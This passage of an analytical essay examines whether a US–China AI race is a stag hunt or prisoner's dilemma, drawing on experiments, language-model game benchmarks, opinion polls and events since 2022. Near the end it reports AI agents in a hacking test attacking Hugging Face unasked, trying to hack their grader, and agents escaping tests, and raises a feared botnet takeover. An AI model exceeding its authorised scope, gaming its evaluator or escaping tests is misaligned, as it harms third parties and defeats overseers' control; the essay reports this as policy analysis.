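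Suppose each pot is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.3, and the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it fights immediately. Fighting is then worth 1.3 to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 1 in the first stage and has no reason to keep a promise about the second, so the declining player fights. Both could do better if the rising player could commit to a later payment.

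Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to its second offer, but the differences were much smaller than theory predicts. Free conversation and repeated play with the same partner also reduced wars. When fighting was very costly, wars almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. A state about to win an AI race might therefore reassure its rival more by sharing some benefits early than by promising to share them later.

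### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 of them finished. Their average age was about 28, roughly half were women, and 44 per cent were South African. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development (restraint), which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit (worth 2 pence) if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 units and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The company in front at the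 end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, and it lost all its earnings from the race if one occurred. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

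A single round is a deadlock, because Unsafe always pays more and both companies earn more when both choose it. The prize and the risk of a setback can change this over a whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han first analyse the race as a choice between two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. With an average of nine rounds and a maximum risk of r, the payoffs are:

R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59

S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

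T = (1 − r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − r)

P = (1 − r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − r)

Safe is the better reply to Safe when r is above about 0.515, and Unsafe is the better reply to Unsafe when r is below about 0.921. Between these values, the two-strategy game is a stag hunt, with equilibria where everyone plays Safe or everyone plays Unsafe. The 60 and 90 per cent conditions are inside this range, but the 10 per cent condition is not. The table also gives the trust threshold implied by these payoffs and the average share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards.

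| Maximum risk | T | P | Two-strategy game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

Participants behaved almost the same when the risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. If they had treated the race as a choice between these two strategies, many more of them should have chosen Safe at the higher risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make people act more safely and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

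One possible reason is that participants could change course in every round. Against an opponent that always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this carries a 10 per cent risk and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Always choosing Safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

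Fernández Domingos and Han also analyse a larger game, adding two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At 10 and 60 per cent, every equilibrium strategy in this game starts with Unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy. None of the three conditions has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium in the larger game, so the experiment does not cleanly test how people choose between them.

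Participants responded to each other's choices. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was weaker and only borderline significant in a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe than others.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the main analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third if both companies had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being behind did not appear to have this effect. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment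 would have to confirm them.

The higher number of unsafe choices in the 10 per cent condition is also hard to interpret. The researchers added this condition later, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer significant after they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. They recommend reducing competitive pressure, but every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment does not show how much that would help.

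### Role-played races

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom, which reduces experimental control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that, besides the racing and deception described earlier, teams commonly stole each other's AI models or technical secrets. Rival teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. In many races, the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

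The facilitators came to think that an agreement between opposing states would need to guarantee the autonomy of each government, democratic or not. If both sides believed the guarantee, it would make losing less terrible and so lower the trust threshold. The games suggest this idea but do not test it, because the facilitators did not compare similar groups of players with and without a guarantee.

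### Language models as players

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios on subjects such as autonomous weapons. The scenarios included 317 stag hunts and 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Each model played against itself. The table shows how often four of the models chose what was best for both sides together.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
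|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 47% |

Five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, where cooperation should be easier. The models seem to have responded to the stories as well as to the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

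In a further test with six models, adding a trusted mediator raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games. Messages between the players also helped overall, but in the game of chicken they raised the rate of crashes from 6 to 26 per cent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

These choices are not evidence about how governments would act, because a model loses nothing when it alone shows restraint, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. The results matter more for officials who ask a model for advice, since the advice may change depending on how they describe the same strategic problem.

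### From students to states

Small stakes alone do not make the laboratory results irrelevant, because the trust threshold depends on relative payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the threshold. A larger problem is that the relative payoffs may differ in a real race. In the AI race experiment, a company could avoid all risk by finishing second, but losing control of a real ASI could destroy the loser along with the winner.

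Governments also decide differently from students. They have expert staff and more time, but they must deal with voters, companies and armed forces, and they may get only one chance. The percentages from these experiments therefore cannot serve as estimates of what Washington or Beijing would do.

The effect of group size is more likely to carry over, because when everyone must show restraint, players in a larger group need more confidence in each of the others, whoever they are. The students in the large groups knew their payoffs exactly, had no history of conflict and all wanted the same outcome, but still failed to reach it. The United States and China lack those advantages, though they can negotiate and arrange inspections, which the students could not.

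## What publics and elites believe about the rival

Surveys could show what Americans and Chinese expect of each other's governments by asking them directly, which experiments with students cannot do. But most polls about AI cover something else, and commentators often treat the answers to four different questions as interchangeable.

| Question | What it measures in the game |
|---|---|
| How dangerous is AI? | The chance of catastrophe (q) and how bad it would be (D) |
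| Should our country slow down? | The choice itself, which depends on the payoffs and on trust in the rival |
| Will the rival race whatever we do? | The chance that the rival is a committed racer, which limits how high p can be |
| What does the rival believe about us? | A higher-order belief, which helps to predict what a rival with stag hunt payoffs will do |

Someone who says "we can't slow down, because China won't" is basing their answer to the second question on their answer to the third. They may also think AI is very dangerous, and they may never have considered the fourth question.

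### Danger

Large majorities of Americans see AI as dangerous. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that works for stronger AI rules, polled 1,007 likely voters. It found that 84 per cent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The statement combined two claims, so a voter who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to address it would probably have agreed too. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

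Neither result gives a value for q. People might call either a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent chance "a real possibility". In the small model used earlier, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 2 per cent chance makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, while a 40 per cent chance makes it a stag hunt.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Such a forecast has to be converted into q, the chance of catastrophe if someone builds ASI. Suppose a forecaster sees exactly a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance of ASI within the decade, and thinks only ASI could cause extinction. Then q is 20 per cent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, using 20 per cent for q instead of 10 lowers the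 trust threshold from 100 per cent to 44.

Forecasts of when ASI will arrive also matter, because restraint is harder to sustain when the prize seems close. But an expert can be right about the danger and the date without knowing whether Beijing would stop if Washington did. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite as evidence that a moratorium is becoming more plausible also don't show this, because they measure perceived danger rather than trust in the rival.

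### Slowing down when nobody mentions the rival

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times. Almost a third were unsure or did not answer. Later that month the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

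These answers reflect both how respondents value the outcomes and what they guess China would do. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 25 would slow down whatever China did, 20 would never slow down, and 55 would slow down only if they trusted China to do the same. If 30 of those 55 trust China enough, a poll shows 55 per cent support for slowing down. If a crisis then cuts the number who trust China from 30 to 10, support falls to 35 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger of AI or the value of winning.

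### Slowing down when the rival might not

A passing mention of competition does not seem to weaken support for caution. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

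But these questions ask which goal matters more, and a respondent can choose safety while still assuming that the United States will remain ahead. A Gallup survey did mention a drawback, slower development, but that is easier to accept than being overtaken. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would put speed first.

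Opinion is more divided when the question says that the United States could fall behind. Goddard reports that respondents in the Politico poll were split on whether slowing down was acceptable given that risk. But Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, writes that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead. The results may differ partly because Change Research asked about stricter rules, which many people could support without wanting development to slow much.

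In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55 per cent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 per cent opposed it. The question included the objection that "adversaries like China" would continue without restrictions, while the argument in favour mentioned coordinating with allies. The poll therefore came closer to asking whether a group of countries should accept limits while China races, and its result does not measure support for mutual restraint with China.

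Many Americans want both safety and a lead over China in AI. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. These goals conflict if only the United States slows down, but both could be met if China did too.

In an AI Policy Institute survey, 64 per cent of respondents supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries. We can't tell from this whether they see the race as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains from its rival's restraint in both and so has a reason to slow the rival.

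### The missing comparison

None of these results comes from a question in which China slows down too. The polls therefore provide some evidence of how Americans rank the two outcomes in which the rival races (S and P), but almost none of how they rank the two in which it holds back (R and T). The ranking of R and T is what distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

A pollster could fill the gap with two questions. If inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped building more powerful AI, should the United States stop too? If they had confirmed that China was continuing, should the United States stop anyway? Because both questions specify what China is doing, the answers would not depend on whether respondents trust China.

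| Stop if China stops? | Stop if China continues? | The game as the respondent sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stag hunt |
| Yes | Yes | Harmony |
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| No | Yes | Chicken |

As a third question, researchers could ask whether it would be better for both countries to stop than for both to continue. The answers would separate the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock and show whether people in the first row prefer mutual restraint, as a stag hunt requires.

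### Does talk of a race change opinions?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an early experiment on attitudes toward an AI race as part of *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about humanity's common interests, or no message. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and, separately, whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Because the questions were separate, people could support both policies, which they could not do if forced to choose between safety and leadership. However, neither question specified whether China would cooperate.

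America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 per cent, while half still preferred limits. Everyone heard about the threat, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed which one the pollster wanted.

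Even if the change was real, its cause is unclear. The reminder may have persuaded people that losing to China would be worse than they had thought (a change in L) or that China was going to race (a change in p). A government that wanted to restore support for restraint would need to know which, because promising the loser a share of the benefits addresses the first worry and inspections address the second. An experiment could separate the two by randomly varying what people read about China's intentions while keeping what they read about the consequences of losing the same.

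Other changes to a poll question's wording can affect the answers as much as mentioning China does. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban won by 63 per cent to 17 when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66 to 21 when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the support for a ban as mainly a rejection of unregulated AI. Quoting only the 63 per cent would greatly overstate how many Americans think a halt is the best policy.

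### What Americans think of China

Americans have clearer views about the importance of leading in AI than about who leads. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Thirty-six per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. If ChinaTalk's estimate of a six- to seven-month American lead is right, three times as many people named the wrong country as the right one.

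The mistake could affect what people want their government to do. In the Subversion case described earlier, pausing benefits the leader but not the laggard, so Americans who wrongly think their country is behind may reject a pause that would benefit it. But the connection looks weak in practice. Democrats and people who lean Democratic were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43 per cent against 30), but less likely to say that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead (34 per cent against 54).

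Pew's questions cover China's ability and the value of winning. A May 2026 survey by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos came closer to covering China's motives. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports that Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but also wanted a strong trading relationship with it. The survey question was not about AI. Even a government that seeks dominance might fear losing control of ASI more than it wants to win, so a belief that China seeks dominance doesn't settle whether it would race regardless.

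The nearest measure of trust comes from America's New Majority Project, which found that 4 per cent of Americans, and 16 per cent of the youngest adults, had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. These figures count only people who gave the most trusting answer, so we cannot tell how many were above a trust threshold of 44 per cent, or even 80. A better question would ask for a number: "If the United States stopped building more powerful AI, how likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that China would stop too?"

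### What the rival believes

None of these surveys measures what Americans think Chinese leaders expect of the United States, though in a stag hunt this question may be the most important of the four.

To measure these beliefs, researchers could put three questions to officials in both countries:

- Should your government hold back if the other does?
- What percentage of officials in the other country would say yes to that question?
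- What percentage would officials in the other country guess for yours?

Suppose 70 per cent of officials on each side would say yes, and each government treats its estimate of the other side's percentage as the chance that the other will hold back. If both estimates are only 30 per cent and the trust threshold is 44 per cent, both governments race. Publishing the officials' own answers could end that race, because 70 per cent is above the threshold.

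But officials on each side might correctly guess 70 per cent and still believe that the other side's guess about them is only 30. Each side would then expect the other to race out of fear, and would race too. Answers to the first two questions would suggest that the two governments trust each other, and only answers to the third would show that each thinks the other distrusts it.

### Evidence from China

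The best-known surveys that include the Chinese public are about AI in everyday life. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025), 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. People who like translation apps and driverless taxis may still fear ASI, so the survey is weak evidence of how dangerous the Chinese public thinks ASI is, and no evidence of what they expect Washington to do. Ipsos also recruits its Chinese respondents online, and they are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole.

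Fear of punishment distorts answers to political questions. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When they asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party. They also used list experiments, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Half the respondents see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. By this method, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. Answers to a direct question about whether China should slow its AI development could be distorted in the same way, because the government has already rejected the idea.

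Chinese survey answers about AI safety are also hard to translate, because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A respondent who says that AI *anquan* should come first might want to prevent a loss of control, which favours restraint, or to protect the state from foreign technology, which could favour a faster national programme.

Outsiders rely heavily on people who study or work with Chinese officials to learn what those officials think. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". She says that officials in Washington do not deny that AI is risky, but that their main worry about China is technological competition.

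If Wang is right about Beijing, Chinese officials may see an American proposal for mutual restraint as another move in the race. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not change that, because they doubt American motives. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might not be the right way to approach Chinese companies and the government. She suggested smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and preventing terrorists from misusing AI.

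Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, proposes that each country reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Neither country would then need to trust the other, but this works only for measures worth taking even if the other country does nothing, as in a harmony game.

These analysts probably know more about Chinese policy than most survey respondents. But a journalist chose them, and they may mostly meet officials and researchers who are willing to talk to foreigners. Their accounts cannot show how many Chinese officials would support a mutual pause, or whether those officials have the power to decide on one.

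### Publics and those who decide

In both countries, decision-makers may think differently from the public. President Donald Trump is the clearest American example. He opposes slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage, while 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

This may be partly because Trump's supporters differ from the public as a whole. About three-quarters of Democrats in that poll said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. Goddard notes that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep a lead over other countries. A Republican president who pays most attention to his own voters therefore faces less pressure to slow down than the national figures suggest.

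Officials can also see intelligence on Chinese chips, data centres and military plans that the public cannot, so they may be more confident about which country leads. They may value winning differently too, because they would direct the power that ASI brought and be blamed for falling behind. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, but they may still worry about unrest if AI destroys jobs or causes a disaster.

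American majorities for slowing down should raise Chinese officials' estimate of p if those officials think public opinion will affect US policy. They have reason to doubt that it will. TIME reported in 2024 that 82 per cent of Americans in earlier AI Policy Institute polling preferred to slow AI development, but two years later The Straits Times wrote that calls for federal action had produced little. An election in which AI was the deciding issue would be harder for Beijing to discount, and 74 per cent of the likely voters polled in June 2026 expected AI to become a more important political issue.

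## Events that changed expectations between the United States and China since 2022

An expectation shock is a public event that quickly changes what each side expects the other to do. Several events since 2022 could have had this effect. To show that one did, a historian would need evidence that it changed a government's beliefs about its rival and that the government then did something it had not already planned. Officials' private beliefs will stay mostly hidden until archives open, so the best evidence for now is in budgets, export controls and government programmes.

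| Date | Event | Belief it could most easily change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States limits chip exports to China | What Washington intends |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | What American AI can do |
| November 2024 | A US commission proposes a Manhattan Project for AGI | What Washington intends |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | What Chinese AI can do |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | What American AI can do, and how dangerous AI is |
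| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | How dangerous AI is |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace | All of these |

### Chip controls and ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China could use the chips to develop weapons. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials could therefore see the controls as part of a plan to keep China behind.

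China challenged the US chip export controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in 2024 it set up a third state chip fund, worth about $47 billion. But China had set up the first of these funds in 2014, and in 2017 it had announced its goal of leading the world in AI. The controls probably made China's existing goal of self-sufficiency more urgent.

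*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a gradual cycle. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger ones. Each round can look like a response to the latest news even when both governments are continuing policies that are years old.

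OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days after the chip controls, so the controls cannot have been a response to its success. The Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba followed with their own chatbots in March and April 2023. Beijing's most visible early step was to regulate generative AI. It published draft rules, largely about content, in April and brought a revised version into force in August. This suggests that Beijing did not think a race to ASI had begun.

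In the West, ChatGPT also drew attention to the dangers of AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea was premature. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer.

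### The Manhattan Project proposal

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. Biden was about to leave office, so a Chinese official might well have thought the recommendation a better guide than the agreement to what Washington would do next.

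But the commission has no money to spend, and Congress did not fund the programme in the following months. A year later, Trump ordered the nearest equivalent, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission was meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using the government's data and laboratories. The proposal did not start an American crash programme to build AGI, though it may have made Chinese officials more suspicious.

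DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 model on 20 November, the day after the commission published its report. The company could not have built the model in response to the proposal, because building such a model takes more than a day.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released the full R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and was free to download. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its market value in one day. Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry. According to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan advised public employees not to use DeepSeek.

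DeepSeek's R1 mainly changed what Americans believed about China's ability, since China's ambition was already public. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a small lead cuts back on safety to stay ahead, so learning that China was close behind could have made Washington less cautious. American policy did become less cautious, but that change began before the market reacted to R1. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 was released, a week before the market fell.

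Companies had also planned the big investments before investors took notice of R1. On 3 January Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. These companies were responding to each other and to expected demand.

R1 more plausibly changed the controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The leaders of the House committee on China called for limits on it within days of the market fall, and in April the administration required a licence to export it. But Washington was also fighting a tariff war with Beijing. It agreed to let sales resume in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. If R1 made the administration more afraid of China, the fear did not last long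 enough to keep the controls in place. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided buying H200s in order to develop its own chip industry.

American and Chinese officials were more openly hostile in what they said to each other. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries that a deal on AI with an authoritarian government could chain them to an "authoritarian master", according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*. A Chinese spokesman answered the next day that China opposed drawing ideological lines and wanted AI to be open source. R1 made that position easier to defend because it was a strong Chinese model that anyone could download.

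Amodei thought people had overreacted. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he says the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer nine months behind can match an earlier model for roughly a third of its original cost. To him, the news was that a Chinese company might have joined the small group able to train leading models, and he thought this made export controls more important.

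Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also found no strong evidence that DeepSeek used computing power more efficiently than American companies. It estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It described China's strategy as following closely in models, catching up in chips over about ten years, and deploying AI in factories and weapons faster than the United States. It argued that Chinese leaders could accept this gap because they did not really believe in superintelligence. If that is right, Beijing was pursuing a long-term industrial plan, and each new American model probably changed Chinese expectations less than Americans assumed.

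### Mythos and Hugging Face

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A Chinese official could conclude both that AI had become more dangerous and that American companies had a powerful tool that Chinese defenders could not use.

Both governments then considered keeping their best models from foreigners. According to *Trump* (2026), an article on the strongly pro-Trump website RedState, the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June on national security grounds. Fear of China may not be the only reason, because the Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from government use after a separate dispute. The Indian Express reports that Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict overseas access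 to advanced models. Such restrictions would be a marked change for a government that had promoted open-source AI for years.

The two governments also talked more. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm this, according to CBS News. Trump had accepted the invitation to Beijing months before Mythos appeared, so the model did not cause the meeting, although it may have made AI a more urgent subject. In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" of the technology. His warning suggests that Chinese leaders take advanced AI seriously, though it does not show that they expect ASI.

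In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

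The breach gave both governments evidence about the danger of AI but little about each other's intentions, and they may have drawn different lessons from it. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as developers whose agents have escaped from tests, and all four are American or American-owned. Beijing could conclude that American companies are careless and that Chinese AI would be safer, the kind of belief Tan calls a saviour premium.

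On 14 September China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which supports sharing information about risks with other countries. The breach may have influenced the text, but a new version was probably due anyway, since versions 1.0 and 2.0 had appeared in September 2024 and September 2025.

Xiao points out that a government may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might have had only hours to decide whether the US government had sent them. An accident that should have made both governments more afraid of AI could then have made China more afraid of the United States.

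### The case for slowing down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. His announcement received 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Four days later Amodei published his essay.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

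He thought slowing down could give researchers an extra year or two to make AI systems safer. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout the slowdown. He called the idea "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter his essay links to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed with the idea, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

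Amodei also wanted democracies to stay as far ahead of autocracies as possible. He called for continued limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his forecast that these steps would significantly widen America's lead over three to five years, the period when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically.

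*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. But NDTV observes that his phrase about a lead "as large as possible" echoes the Biden administration. Chinese officials had heard almost the same words from Sullivan just before the chip controls of 2022.

### How Beijing heard it

China's Foreign Ministry responded within two days, at a press conference on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the L.A. Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). CBS News translates part of his reply as "narratives of threat". A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei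 contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress.

The essay was only one cause of this anger. Days before it appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, a practice Amodei also wanted to stop. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

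Chinese officials expressed fear of both AI and the United States. In an article published at about the same time, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a later version of the same news story, reports that a top security official, apparently the same man, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere.

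The small model used earlier shows why fear of AI may not be enough. Suppose Beijing put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and thought losing as bad as winning is good. Its trust threshold would be 63 per cent. If Amodei's warning raised its estimate of the danger to 20 per cent, the threshold would fall to 44 per cent. But his plan for a wider American lead might also persuade Beijing that losing would be three times as bad as winning is good, which would bring the threshold back up to 62 per cent.

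Beijing's threshold would rise further, to 77 per cent, if it expected the slowdown to allow more careful development and bring the chance of catastrophe back down to 15 per cent. Beijing would then be less afraid of AI but still more afraid of the United States. Amodei's proposal could therefore make AI safer but leave China less willing to hold back.

There is a serious argument for combining the two. If a wider American lead cut China's chance of winning a race from one half to one quarter, China would gain less by racing. Its trust threshold would fall from 62 to 44 per cent, assuming the danger is 20 per cent and losing is three times as bad as winning is good. Anthropic makes the related claim in a 2026 paper that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. But the same wider lead would give the United States more to gain by racing, because it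 would probably win. The American threshold would rise from 44 to 55 per cent if Washington thought losing was as bad as winning is good.

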